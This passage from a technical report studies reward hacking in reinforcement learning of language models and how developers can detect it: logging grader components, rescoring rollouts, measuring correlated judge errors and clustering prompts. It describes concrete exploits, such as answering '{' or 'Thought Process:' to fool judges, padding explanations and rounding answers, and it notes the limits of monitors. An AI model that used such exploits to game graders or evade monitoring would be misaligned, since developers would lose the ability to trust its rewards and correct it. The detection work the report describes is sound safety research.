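This matters for hacks that work only in a hidden stratum. If the model tries such a hack everywhere, losing reward on the other prompts tends to suppress it, but this can't happen if the model tries it only where it works. Rounding to five significant figures, which the answer checker with the 0.01% tolerance always accepts, may be an example. It leaves whole numbers of up to five digits unchanged, so a model that learned to round would never lose reward on them. Even if large answers were rare, the effective universality of rounding would be close to 1.

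### Two repairs that remove equally many errors

Li and colleagues also tested what the effect means for repairing a grader. They prepared a model with two kinds of leak: one wrong answer that the checker accepts on all 64 prompts, and a separate wrong answer that it accepts on each prompt. One patch removed the universal leak, and the other removed all the separate ones, so each removed 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer. The two runs in each comparison started from the same model.

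| Learning rate | Accuracy advantage from removing the universal leak | Same advantage with separate parameters for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points | 6 points |
| 0.003 | 38 points | 6 points |

At the lower rate (0.001), the universal patch left the model at 98.7% accuracy and the other patch left it at 90.9%. At the higher rate (0.003), the universal patch did better in nine of ten seeds. The last column shows how much of the advantage doesn't need shared weights and arises because the starting model wasn't equally likely to give the two kinds of leak. At the lower rate, shared weights may have added nothing, since the remaining two points are within the margin of error. At the higher rate, they account for about 32 of the 38 points, if the two effects add.

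The training reward was 0.973 or higher under both patches at both learning rates. A developer watching it would have seen two successful runs, even when one model was getting far more answers wrong.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that this limitation applies to every monitor that uses only the logs. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same grader, even though every accepted response is right in the first task and some are wrong in the second. Because the rewards are identical, the model learns the same things, and the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients in the two logs follow the same distribution. The monitor therefore can't tell the tasks apart. A person who reads the responses can, but only by knowing what a right answer looks like, as the developers did when they found a model answering with just "Thought Process:".

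Moya and colleagues also derived a condition for hacks to grow as a share of accepted responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the weights must move to make right answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, and let $q$ be the current share of hacks. The share grows when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers. The second is never negative and increases with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself. But $q$ pools all the prompts, so part of any increase could come from filtering.

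Their remedy audits some of the accepted responses for correctness and adjusts the updates accordingly. In an experiment on a language model, reward rose while correctness dropped, and the adjustment reversed the fall in correctness.

### From two-digit answers to language models

All of the evidence on universality comes from one small transformer. Li and colleagues planted the leaks during supervised training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model discovers a fault. No one has estimated universality or effective universality for a real language model and its grader.

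An identical string also represents only a narrow range of shared errors. Some hacks on language-model judges consist of one string, such as "{", but many are strategies that produce different text each time. In the logic benchmark, the model lists different trains in each problem, and GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule. It is unknown whether updates carry over between two such lists as strongly as between two copies of "97".

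An experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model shows a strategy spreading in this way. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained the model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. A good explanation cites the features that decided the outcome and no others, and a program can identify them exactly. One faulty grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the outcome. Adding features can never make an explanation fail that test, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. One response late in training cited eight features when three were enough. The faulty reward reached 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

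Padding can help on any decision, so it resembles a leak with high universality, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not vary how many prompts it worked on. The padding reward did harm in all ten of their replication runs, and the harm was clear in seven, but its size did not replicate.

Another of their graders supports the view that counting a grader's errors is a poor guide to whether a model will hack it. This grader checked only the words "allow" or "block", not the reasons, so it ranked explanations no better than chance. Yet the model did not hack it. Because nearly every response passed, all the advantages were zero in 137 of 150 steps, and the model learned almost nothing.

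Universality remains a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree. It fits Countdown-Code reasonably well but fits Zhang's result less obviously. If training suppresses errors that work on few prompts, the share of false positives should have fallen, but in Zhang's main model it stayed flat. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Effective universality may explain it. In the multiplication task, a model can answer 97 to any prompt, so the prompts that reject 97 can make that answer less likely. A model wouldn't answer one Python exercise with a wrong program meant for another, so few other prompts would ever reject that program, and its share would stay roughly where it started.

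The evidence on both sides also comes from a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a model with an imperfect reward, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Testing the hypothesis would require gradients for individual prompts on a larger model. Li and colleagues suggest starting with the training responses that Zhang has released.

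## Grouping training metrics by grader and verifier component

A developer can look for a widely shared hack by recording which parts of the grader scored each response, then charting reward by component alongside the usual charts by environment. A hack that exploits a shared comparison rule should stand out in the chart for that rule, however many environments use it. No published training run appears to have compared the two breakdowns, so most of this method is inferred from the earlier cases and from arithmetic.

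### What to record for each rollout

An environment's name is not enough to identify the code that produced a reward. The log for each rollout also needs the following fields:

| Field | Example of an entry | Fault from an earlier case that it would help isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version | Identifier of the exact code and settings | A timer that misses work on other streams |
| Extraction path | "Last number in the response" | An extractor that turns one half into 2 |
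| Comparison rule | "Within 0.01% of the reference" | Acceptance of 10,001 for 10,000 |
| Harness image (the saved system that each container starts from) | Identifier of the image | A test runner that loads files left by the model |
| Judge model | Name and version | Acceptance of a lone "{" |
| Judge prompt | Identifier of the exact wording | Acceptance of "Thought process:" when the prompt includes the question |
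| Deciding component | "Judge, after the rule rejected" | A hack that reaches the judge by failing the rule |

The deciding component is the easiest field to misread. INTELLECT-3's maths environment sends answers that math-verify rejects to the judge, so math-verify decides only the rollouts it accepts, and their pass rate is always 100%. That rate would stay at 100% even if the model stopped solving problems and wrote "{" to get a reward from the judge instead. Counting the rewards each component grants would show the change.

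The model's behaviour also affects which component decides the grade, so groups based on the deciding component change membership during training. A developer can avoid this by grouping prompts by the components that could decide their grades, since those stay fixed. These fixed groups are better for charting a metric over time. Once the metric has risen in one group, the deciding component helps locate the fault.

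### A hack on 8% of the prompts

Suppose that ten environments have 1,000 prompts each, and that one comparison rule decides 80 prompts (8%) in each of them. The pass rate is 50% everywhere. The model then learns a hack that lifts those 80 prompts to 95% and changes nothing else. Each environment's average becomes

$$0.92\times 50\%+0.08\times 95\%=53.6\%$$

Whether anyone would notice depends on the standard error of the change, which is the typical difference between two measurements due to chance. With one independent response per prompt in each measurement, it is

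$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}+\frac{0.536\times 0.464}{1000}}\approx 2.2\text{ points}$$

The rise of 3.6 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone produces a change at least that large about once in nine comparisons. Other groupings of the same responses give very different results:

| Group | Prompts | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
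| One environment | 1,000 | 50% | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| All environments together | 10,000 | 50% | 53.6% | 5.1 |
| The rule's prompts in one environment | 80 | 50% | 95% | 7.4 |
| The rule's prompts in all environments | 800 | 50% | 95% | 23 |
| All other prompts | 9,200 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The overall average clearly rises, and grouping by rule shows that the whole rise comes from 800 prompts. Grouping by environment doesn't show this, because all ten environments rise by the same amount, which looks like general learning.

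If a component decides a share $s$ of the prompts in each of $m$ equal environments, grouping by component multiplies the number of standard errors by about $\sqrt{m/s}$, which is 11 here. The actual gain is about 14 because pass rates near 95% vary less than those near 50%. The method helps most with a component that decides a small share of the prompts in many environments, although splitting the data into many small groups reduces precision.

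Grouping metrics by rule could also give an early warning. With 256 prompts per step, as in *Nemotron 3 Super*, the rule would determine the grade for about 20 of them. Comparing one step before the hack with one step after it would show a rise of 3.7 standard errors for the rule's prompts and 0.3 for an environment's. A real hack would take time to spread, and honest learning would raise scores on other prompts too, so the developer should compare the rule's prompts with the rest of the prompts in the same environments.

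Grouping metrics by component can't help if one component scores every prompt. If a single judge scores all 10,000 prompts and the model finds a phrase that fools it, the judge's average is the same as the overall average, and there are no unaffected prompts for comparison. This happened in the run where the model answered only "Thought Process:". Grouping by a finer field helps only if the hack uses one path through the component, such as an extractor's fallback to the last number.

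### Rescoring stored rollouts

A rise confined to one component may still be real learning. For example, the 800 prompts might all involve converting units, and the model might have learned to convert them. A chart by component only regroups data from the training log, and Moya and colleagues proved that the log can't show whether the rise comes from learning or hacking. They also proved that no correction to training based on the log alone can guarantee fewer hacks without making correct responses less likely.

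The developer therefore needs a second measurement. It consists of keeping the rollouts, rescoring a sample of them with a more trusted grader, and charting the gap for each component $c$:

$$\text{gap}_c=\underset{\text{rollouts in group }c}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[r_{\text{training}}-r_{\text{oracle}}\right]$$

The gap grows if scores on the 800 prompts rose because the model found a hack, and stays the same if they rose because the model learned to solve the prompts. Wrong rejections reduce the gap and can cancel out wrong acceptances, so the developer should also count the two kinds of error separately.

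The more trusted grader can be a patched copy of the original, which takes little effort to make and tests for one suspected fault, or an independent grader, which may uncover faults nobody suspected. Replacing one component at a time makes a gap between the scores easier to explain. Mahmoud and colleagues rescored medical and science answers on 300 test prompts per subject at every 25th training step. They changed only the judge and kept the prompts, rubrics and scoring formula the same, so any gap came from the judge. Because both scores used the same rubrics, the gap could not reveal a poor one.

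Grouping by component reduces the number of rollouts that must be rescored to find a problem. If all the new acceptances in the example are wrong, 100 rollouts from the rule's prompts will include about 45 of them, but 100 from the whole run will include about four, which could easily pass for ordinary disagreement between two graders.

Rescoring one rollout from each of many prompts is also better than rescoring many rollouts from a few. Gupta and Joshi report that grading errors among eight rollouts for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight rollouts give about as much information as $8/(1+7\times 0.53)\approx 1.7$ rollouts from different prompts. They also describe a method that estimates how many of a rule's rejections are wrong by sending about 10% of them to a small language model during training. A search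 for hacks would need a similar sample of acceptances.

A large gap does not always mean that the model has found a hack. In their access-control experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues compared the training reward with the exact score for several faulty graders:

| What the faulty grader checked | Final training reward | Final exact score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word "allow" or "block" | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
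| Whether the cited features were enough to decide the outcome | 0.940 | 0.667 | 0.273 |
| Whether the explanation left out any deciding feature | 0.974 | 0.692 | 0.282 |

The exact score started at 0.731. The three final gaps are almost equal, but the model hacked only the last two graders, by citing unnecessary features. With the grader that checked only one word, the gap was already about 0.27 near the start and hardly changed, so a developer should look for a gap that grows. In two runs with another faulty grader, which could not tell similar features apart, the final gap was at most 0.017 and the exact score rose to 0.844 and 0.806.

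The trusted grader also makes mistakes. In Zhang's main experiment, only about half of the false positives were wrong programs, and for two other models the figures were 45% and 63%. Someone still has to read a sample of the disagreements before attributing them to the training grader.

### When the second grader shares the fault

A second language model may accept the same wrong answers as the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine leading models from seven developers and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

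The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges carried only 2.18 votes' worth of information. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

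Other panels give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to label products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models that compared pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. None of these judges scored rollouts during training, where the correlations could differ.

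With one training judge and one second judge, what matters is how often the second is wrong when the first is. If both have an error rate $e$ and their errors have a correlation $\phi$, that probability is

$$P(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{first wrong})=e+\phi(1-e)$$

If each judge has an error rate of 10%, the chance that a second judge repeats the first judge's error is 10% when the judges are independent, 41% at the correlation between families, and 58% at the correlation within a family. In the worked example, the first judge wrongly accepts 45 of every 100 rollouts. A judge from another family would still reject about 27 of those 45, and one from the same family would reject about 19. Either would produce a large gap, so the measurement is weaker but still useful with an average amount of correlation.

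A particular hack can be much worse than the average, because training reinforces whatever fools the training judge, and a second judge may have the same weakness. For instance, with Qwen2.5-72B as the training judge on MATH problems, Llama3-70B, though from another model family, would have missed most of the "Thought process:" hack. GPT-4o would have exposed it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the reference. The models reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

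A second grader is safer if it works differently from the first, such as a program that calculates the answer, a stricter test or a person. Its reference information also has to be independent. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a grader whose access policy was missing one important rule gave the wrong decision in 10% of 124,416 possible situations. A second grader with the same outdated policy would have made the same errors.

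Developers also need to recheck the second grader late in a run. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If developers used the second grader for reward, the model could learn to fool it too.

### Separating a component from its tasks

A component's metric can also rise because its tasks are easier to learn. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an online summary of the training of the open model Olmo 3, describes a different grader for each kind of task: rules for maths and instruction following, tests for code, and a language model judge for general chat. In such a run, grouping metrics by grader gives the same chart as grouping them by task type. If the judge's metric rises fastest, the trained model may be exploiting a flaw in the judge, or it may be getting better at chat.

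Overlap between environments makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose that maths and physics each use a comparison rule for some prompts and a judge for others, and that their pass rates change as follows:

| | Prompts that the rule decides | Prompts that the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +5 points | +35 points |
| Physics | +10 points | +40 points |

A regression splits the change for environment $e$ and component $c$ into separate terms:

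$$\Delta_{e,c}=\mu+\alpha_e+\beta_c+\varepsilon_{e,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the general change, $\alpha_e$ is the environment's contribution, $\beta_c$ is the component's contribution, and $\varepsilon_{e,c}$ is the remainder. In the table, the change is 30 points larger with the judge than with the rule in both subjects, and 5 points larger in physics than in maths with both components. If maths used only the rule and physics only the judge, the developer would see +5 and +40 and could not tell how much of the 35-point difference came from the judge.

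Even with overlap, the regression can be misleading because prompts are not assigned to components at random. Short numerical answers tend to go to a rule and longer answers to a judge, so the 30 points might reflect faster learning on longer answers. A fault may also raise reward in only some environments. The agent exploited the Gaia2 judge, for example, only in search scenarios. A single term for the judge would average that effect across all its environments, so the developer would need an extra term for the combination of judge and search.

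When prompts suit more than one grader, a developer could randomly assign one to each prompt within each environment and keep it for the whole run. Each grader's group would then contain a similar mix of tasks, so a large difference in how the groups' metrics change would suggest that the graders caused it. All responses to a prompt need the same grader because GRPO compares them with each other. If a lenient grader scored one response and a strict grader scored another, their advantages would depend partly on which grader each response happened to get.

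In the worked example, 400 of the 800 prompts could keep the original rule and 400 could get a patched one. Real learning would raise the pass rate on both halves. If a hack instead raises it to 95% under the original rule while the patched half stays at 50%, the difference is about 16 standard errors. Both halves train the same model, so the hack would probably spread to the patched half and fail there, which would widen the difference.

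Random assignment might also weaken the hack, because the hack would earn reward on only half of the prompts. Models similarly ignored the "python" trigger when it led to reward half the time. Nobody appears to have tested whether randomly assigning graders has this effect, and a model that sees the same prompts repeatedly might learn which grader scores each one.

Because the model is shared, this design also can't measure how much harm a faulty grader does. Measuring that takes separate runs, as in Zhang's comparison of the original and extended tests, the closest published design. Zhang had to train everything twice, but could rule out an average loss of more than 0.75 percentage points on held-out tasks (with 95% confidence).

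### What developers log and audit now

Common training tools already offer parts of this breakdown. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes logging the average reward from each reward function. Swift, another training library, logs the average and the standard deviation. PSRL's *RLVR* guide describes validation accuracy for each data source, which is closer to a breakdown by environment. But a reward function isn't the same as a verifier component, because two functions can call the same extractor and one function can contain several comparison rules.

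Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the grader's identity, version and extraction settings, along with its error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward. These recommendations cover a study as a whole, but charts that group metrics by component would need the same information for every rollout.

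Among the large developers, OpenAI came closest to a component audit when it compared responses to the same task and traced the goblins to one reward signal. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes checking environments for reward hacks before training and monitoring rollouts during it. The checks led to numerous fixes but missed some faulty environments. In a test, the monitoring caught about 90% of a varied set of reward hacks. A later version of the report clarifies that the test covered one key component of the monitoring system. The monitoring did not reliably catch a hack in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a judge accepts it. That hack could work in every environment with the same judge, so component charts and rescoring might catch it.

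The report also describes a fault that let reward code read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training rollouts. The fault affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments, and had also affected two earlier models. It was not a reward hack, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed the model's reasoning. Anthropic could count the affected rollouts and name the areas, so it presumably had some record of how the reward code handled them, but the report does not mention charts of reward by component.

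Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing higher-risk environments for several weeks, with some to stay paused until people had reviewed them. Pausing an environment stops every hack in it, but exploiting a fault in a shared judge or harness would still earn reward in the environments that keep running.

A fair test of component charts needs known hacks that recur across environments. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built 21 text games with such hacks. They hid a file with the solution in 13 single-player games and planted a game-specific bug in five of them. In the eight two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program detects each hack exactly, without a judge.

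The games are designed to evaluate finished models, but the results already show why the grouping matters. GPT-5.4 hacked in 8.5% of attempts on average across the four types, but its rate was 28% for the bugs, 0% for the solution files and 2.9% for each of the two-player hacks. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of attempts but inserted text in only 5.7%. Researchers could train a model on these games, hide the records of which hack it used, and see whether charts grouped by shared component reveal the hacks sooner than charts grouped by game.

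## Clustering prompts to find groups that nobody labelled

Charts by component only work for properties that somebody logged. OpenAI could group ChatGPT's traffic by the "Nerdy" prompt because users chose it as a setting. Most prompt styles, such as a request to explain something to a beginner, have no such setting, and nobody adds a log field for a style they haven't noticed.

Slice discovery automatically searches a model's inputs and outputs for slices, which are unlabelled groups of similar inputs on which the model behaves alike, usually by making the same kind of mistake. Researchers developed it for classifiers. No published training run appears to have used it to find reward hacks that span multiple environments, so the adaptation described below is a proposal.

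### Grouping by embeddings, labels and predictions

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-step method. The first step turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space.

A mixture model then sorts the images. It assumes that each image belongs to one of $k$ hidden groups, and that each group has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts the groups to maximise

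$$\ell=\sum_i\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ means membership in group $j$, $z_i$ is the image's embedding, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction. With $\gamma=0$, the groups depend only on the embeddings. A large $\gamma$ groups images with the same kind of error, even if they look less alike.

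In the last step, Domino names each group. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, a group of cars photographed at night would probably get the name "car".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers, each with a known group on which it did badly. Domino found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. There were three kinds of group: rare subclasses, groups with many wrong labels, and groups where the classifier relied on a misleading shortcut, such as the chest drains in the X-ray study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. For shortcuts in natural images, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. This suggests the mixture model may do poorly at finding reward hacks, which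 are more like shortcuts than rare subclasses.

### Errors that share a cause

Two similar images can mislead a classifier for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore ask that the errors in a group have the same cause. (This is not the Berkeley team that audited agent benchmarks.) They define the cause through the training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z$ would change if a developer removed the training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

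$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Two errors have the same cause if the same training examples contributed to both.

Comparing errors directly would require one number per training example, so Wang and colleagues compress each example into an influence embedding $\mu(z)$, usually of 100 numbers, chosen so that $\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$ approximates $I(z',z)$. They then group the test examples with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its examples.

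In a simplified version that uses only the classifier's last layer, two examples tend to end up together when this product is large:

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\times\big[x\cdot x'\big]$$

The first factor compares the errors, since $y$ is the true label and $p$ the predicted probabilities. The second compares the classifier's internal representations, $x$ and $x'$. The method therefore groups examples by both appearance and type of error, and it has no $\gamma$ to tune.

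In one case, the method put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same group. The training images most responsible for these errors contained clock hands, which look like thin snakes. The method also worked on text. A news classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 articles, and nine groups contained about 440 of them. In one group of 45, the classifier had filed every business story under world news, perhaps because the stories named a country.

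On Domino's own benchmark, the method beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and fault. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 64% for Domino, but its false discovery rate was higher, at 15% compared with 7%. Wang and colleagues note that someone still has to work out which feature caused the errors.

### Comparing discovered groups with recorded ones

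Hospitals can check a classifier separately on groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex and age. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared this with a version of the clustering method Domino that doesn't need true labels, which are often missing once a model is in use. They used one part of the data to form 15 groups and another to measure accuracy.

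None of the 20 attributes recorded with the chest X-rays revealed a group with accuracy below 60%. Some of the discovered groups were below that level, although most had an accuracy of around 90%. The discovered groups did not match sex, age or ethnicity. In a controlled test, the researchers added a hospital tag to some X-rays without recording it, and the discovered groups revealed the resulting gap in accuracy.

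Their most extreme result, a group of 738 skin lesion images with an accuracy of only 5%, needs more caution. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. The mixture model used the classifier's predictions, with $\gamma$ set to 50, so it could group together lesions that the classifier had called malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so most of the classifier's malignant calls are probably wrong, whatever the lesions look like. The 5% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the lesions have anything else in common.

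The same problem would arise in a training log. A mixture model that used rewards would group prompts with high rewards together even if they had nothing else in common.

### Adapting the search to a training log

A developer would start with a fixed set of prompts from every environment and score the model's responses to them early and late in training. A text-embedding model would then turn each prompt into a vector $z_i$.

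Clustering these vectors directly would mostly recover the environments, because maths prompts resemble other maths prompts. To avoid this, the developer subtracts the average vector of the prompt's environment, $\bar z_{e(i)}$:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i-\bar z_{e(i)}$$

Domino's subtraction of the class average is a precedent. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a project that turns software into environments for agents, reaches a similar goal through its instructions to a language model. The model summarised 2,981 task attempts, then looked for patterns in shuffled batches from different environments. The instructions banned naming programs or their buttons and menus.

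Subtracting each environment's average embedding works well if a style is uncommon in each environment. Suppose the style shifts a prompt's embedding by a vector $v$ and appears in a share $s$ of an environment's prompts. After the subtraction, the shift is $(1-s)v$ for prompts with the style and $-sv$ for the others. If 6% of the prompts have the style, those prompts keep 94% of the shift. If every prompt in an environment has the style, the subtraction removes the shift completely, so the developer should also cluster the original vectors.

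The next step is to cluster the adjusted vectors without using rewards. K-means puts every prompt in a cluster, while HDBSCAN leaves out isolated prompts, which may suit a run where most prompts have no distinctive style.

For each cluster $c$, the developer compares the change in reward with the change on other prompts from the same environments:

$$D_c=\sum_e q_{e,c}\,\big(\Delta_{e,c}-\Delta_{e,\text{rest}}\big)$$

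Here $q_{e,c}$ is the share of the cluster that comes from environment $e$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the changes in average reward inside and outside the cluster. A large $D_c$ in a cluster drawn from many environments is the pattern to look for. If nearly all of a cluster comes from one environment, the cause is more likely to be specific to that environment.

Someone then reads prompts and responses from the cluster and suggests what they have in common. To test the suggestion, the developer rewrites the prompts in a neutral style without changing the task and generates new responses. The reward should fall if it depended on the original style.

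In the closest published test, researchers rephrased responses instead of prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an argument. Rephrasing the trained model's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

### Four environments and one lenient judge

Suppose four environments have 1,000 prompts each and one judge scores them all, so a chart by component would show only the overall average. In each environment, 60 prompts ask for an explanation suitable for a beginner. The model learns to answer these with a cheerful analogy that doesn't solve the problem, and the judge usually accepts it. The pass rate on these 240 prompts rises from 40% to 90%. On the other prompts, real improvement raises it from 40% to 45%.

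Clustering is never perfect, so suppose that one cluster contains 200 of the 240 prompts along with 100 others:

| Group | Prompts | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each environment | 1,000 | 40% | 47.7% |
| The cluster | 300 | 40% | 75% |
| All prompts outside the cluster | 3,700 | 40% | 45.5% |

Each environment's score rises by 7.7 points, which looks like ordinary progress. The cluster's score rises by 35 points, 29.5 more than that of the other prompts. With one response per prompt in each measurement, that difference is more than seven standard errors, even though a third of the cluster's prompts don't belong in it.

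The developer then removes the request for a beginner's explanation and has both the judge and a more trusted grader score the new responses:

| Pass rate in the cluster | Original wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 75% | 45% |
| Trusted grader | 22% | 45% |

The first row shows that the reward depends on the wording, but the second row is needed to show a hack. A request for a simple explanation might help a model think, in which case the trusted grader's pass rate would also be higher with the original wording.

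### Chance clusters and clusters by topic

A developer who searches many clusters will find some that rise by chance. If the developer divides the same 4,000 prompts into 50 clusters of 80, the change in each cluster has a standard error of about 8 points. Even with no hack, the cluster that rises most should rise about 18 points more than average.

The remedy is to look for suspicious clusters in half of the prompts, assign the other half to the same cluster centres, and measure the change again. A chance rise should mostly disappear in the second half. Bissoto and colleagues likewise formed their groups on one set of data and tested them on another.

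Reading the samples removes other spurious clusters. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on bioinformatics research, clustered the recorded failures and set aside three clusters that contained no failure by the agents.

Topics are harder to rule out because, like styles, they can recur across environments. If the model learns to convert units, its scores on a cluster of unit-conversion problems will rise in every environment that has them, and the rise will persist in the second half of the prompts. As with charts by component, the developer has to rescore the responses to tell this improvement from a hack.

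A developer could get fewer clusters based on topic by having a language model describe only the style of each prompt and then clustering the descriptions. *TraceDance* (2026) clustered descriptions of 20,000 agent sessions, although the goal was to sort them by domain and task.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions from a cluster

The proposal relies on a person seeing what the prompts in a cluster have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students. The students looked at groups of photos in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe, and described where they thought it did badly. The researchers then collected new photos that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower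 than on the object in general.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

The results cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough photos. Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions it led to were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance.

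Descriptions that fitted most of a group were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos on display were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because slice discovery selects errors. A group might contain only the photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even if it got most such photos right. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of groups.

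After describing a cluster in a training log, a developer should therefore find all the prompts that fit the description, including those outside the cluster, and measure the change in reward on them. In the worked example, this would add the 40 beginner prompts that the clustering missed. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people examples that contradict their description.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing AI agent failures, automates a related check. A language model describes each group of failures, then tests the description against the most similar failures outside the group. If the description also fits those, the group remains unresolved. Having two or three people describe each cluster independently would also help, because disagreement would show that the samples aren't enough to establish what the cluster has in common.

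### One question template behind most of a gain

An audio experiment shows how much of an average can come from one kind of prompt. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 1,000 audio questions without the answer key. The model answered each question many times and earned a reward for each answer that matched its most common one. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.9%, a net gain of 35 correct answers.

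| Questions | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the words with a stressed or unstressed phoneme | 153 | 40.5% | 55.6% | 23 |
| All others | 847 | 60.4% | 61.9% | 12 |

About two thirds of the gain came from the 15% of questions that used one template. The model's reasoning did not support its answers to these questions. In one response, it listed three words and then answered "five". Vakada and colleagues suspect that it had learned to give smaller numbers, which are more often correct in this dataset. They think the gain on the other questions is small enough to be variation between runs.

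Rescoring would not have exposed this, because the accuracies already come from the answer key and the model did get more of these questions right. The researchers found the template by reading samples of improved and wrong answers, then counted every question that used it. Clustering would probably have found it too, since a fixed template is about the easiest pattern to cluster. A style that different prompts express in different words would be harder to find.

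The same researchers found a second template in a set of 1,000 questions about pictures. Forty-nine of the questions asked for the age gap between two people in a photo, and the trained model answered 0 to all of them. Only one of those answers was correct, compared with none before training, so a search for clusters with rising accuracy would miss the template. The training reward would probably have revealed it, because answers earn the reward when they all agree with each other, and the cluster would have had nearly perfect reward with almost no correct answers.

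Vakada and colleagues recommend checking results by template whenever a model trains on its own majority answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results by category for all training with imperfect graders.

### Comparing ten transcripts instead of judging one

A language model can help a developer read a suspicious cluster. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether a model detects hacks better when it can compare transcripts. They used 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, of which 249 contained no hacks and the rest contained one or more of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

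The main score was macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for hacks with the F1 for honest transcripts. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 0.45 when it saw one transcript at a time and 0.63 when it saw ten together. Random guessing on a set with this mix would score about 0.5, so the single-transcript result was worse than chance. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw single transcripts, everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

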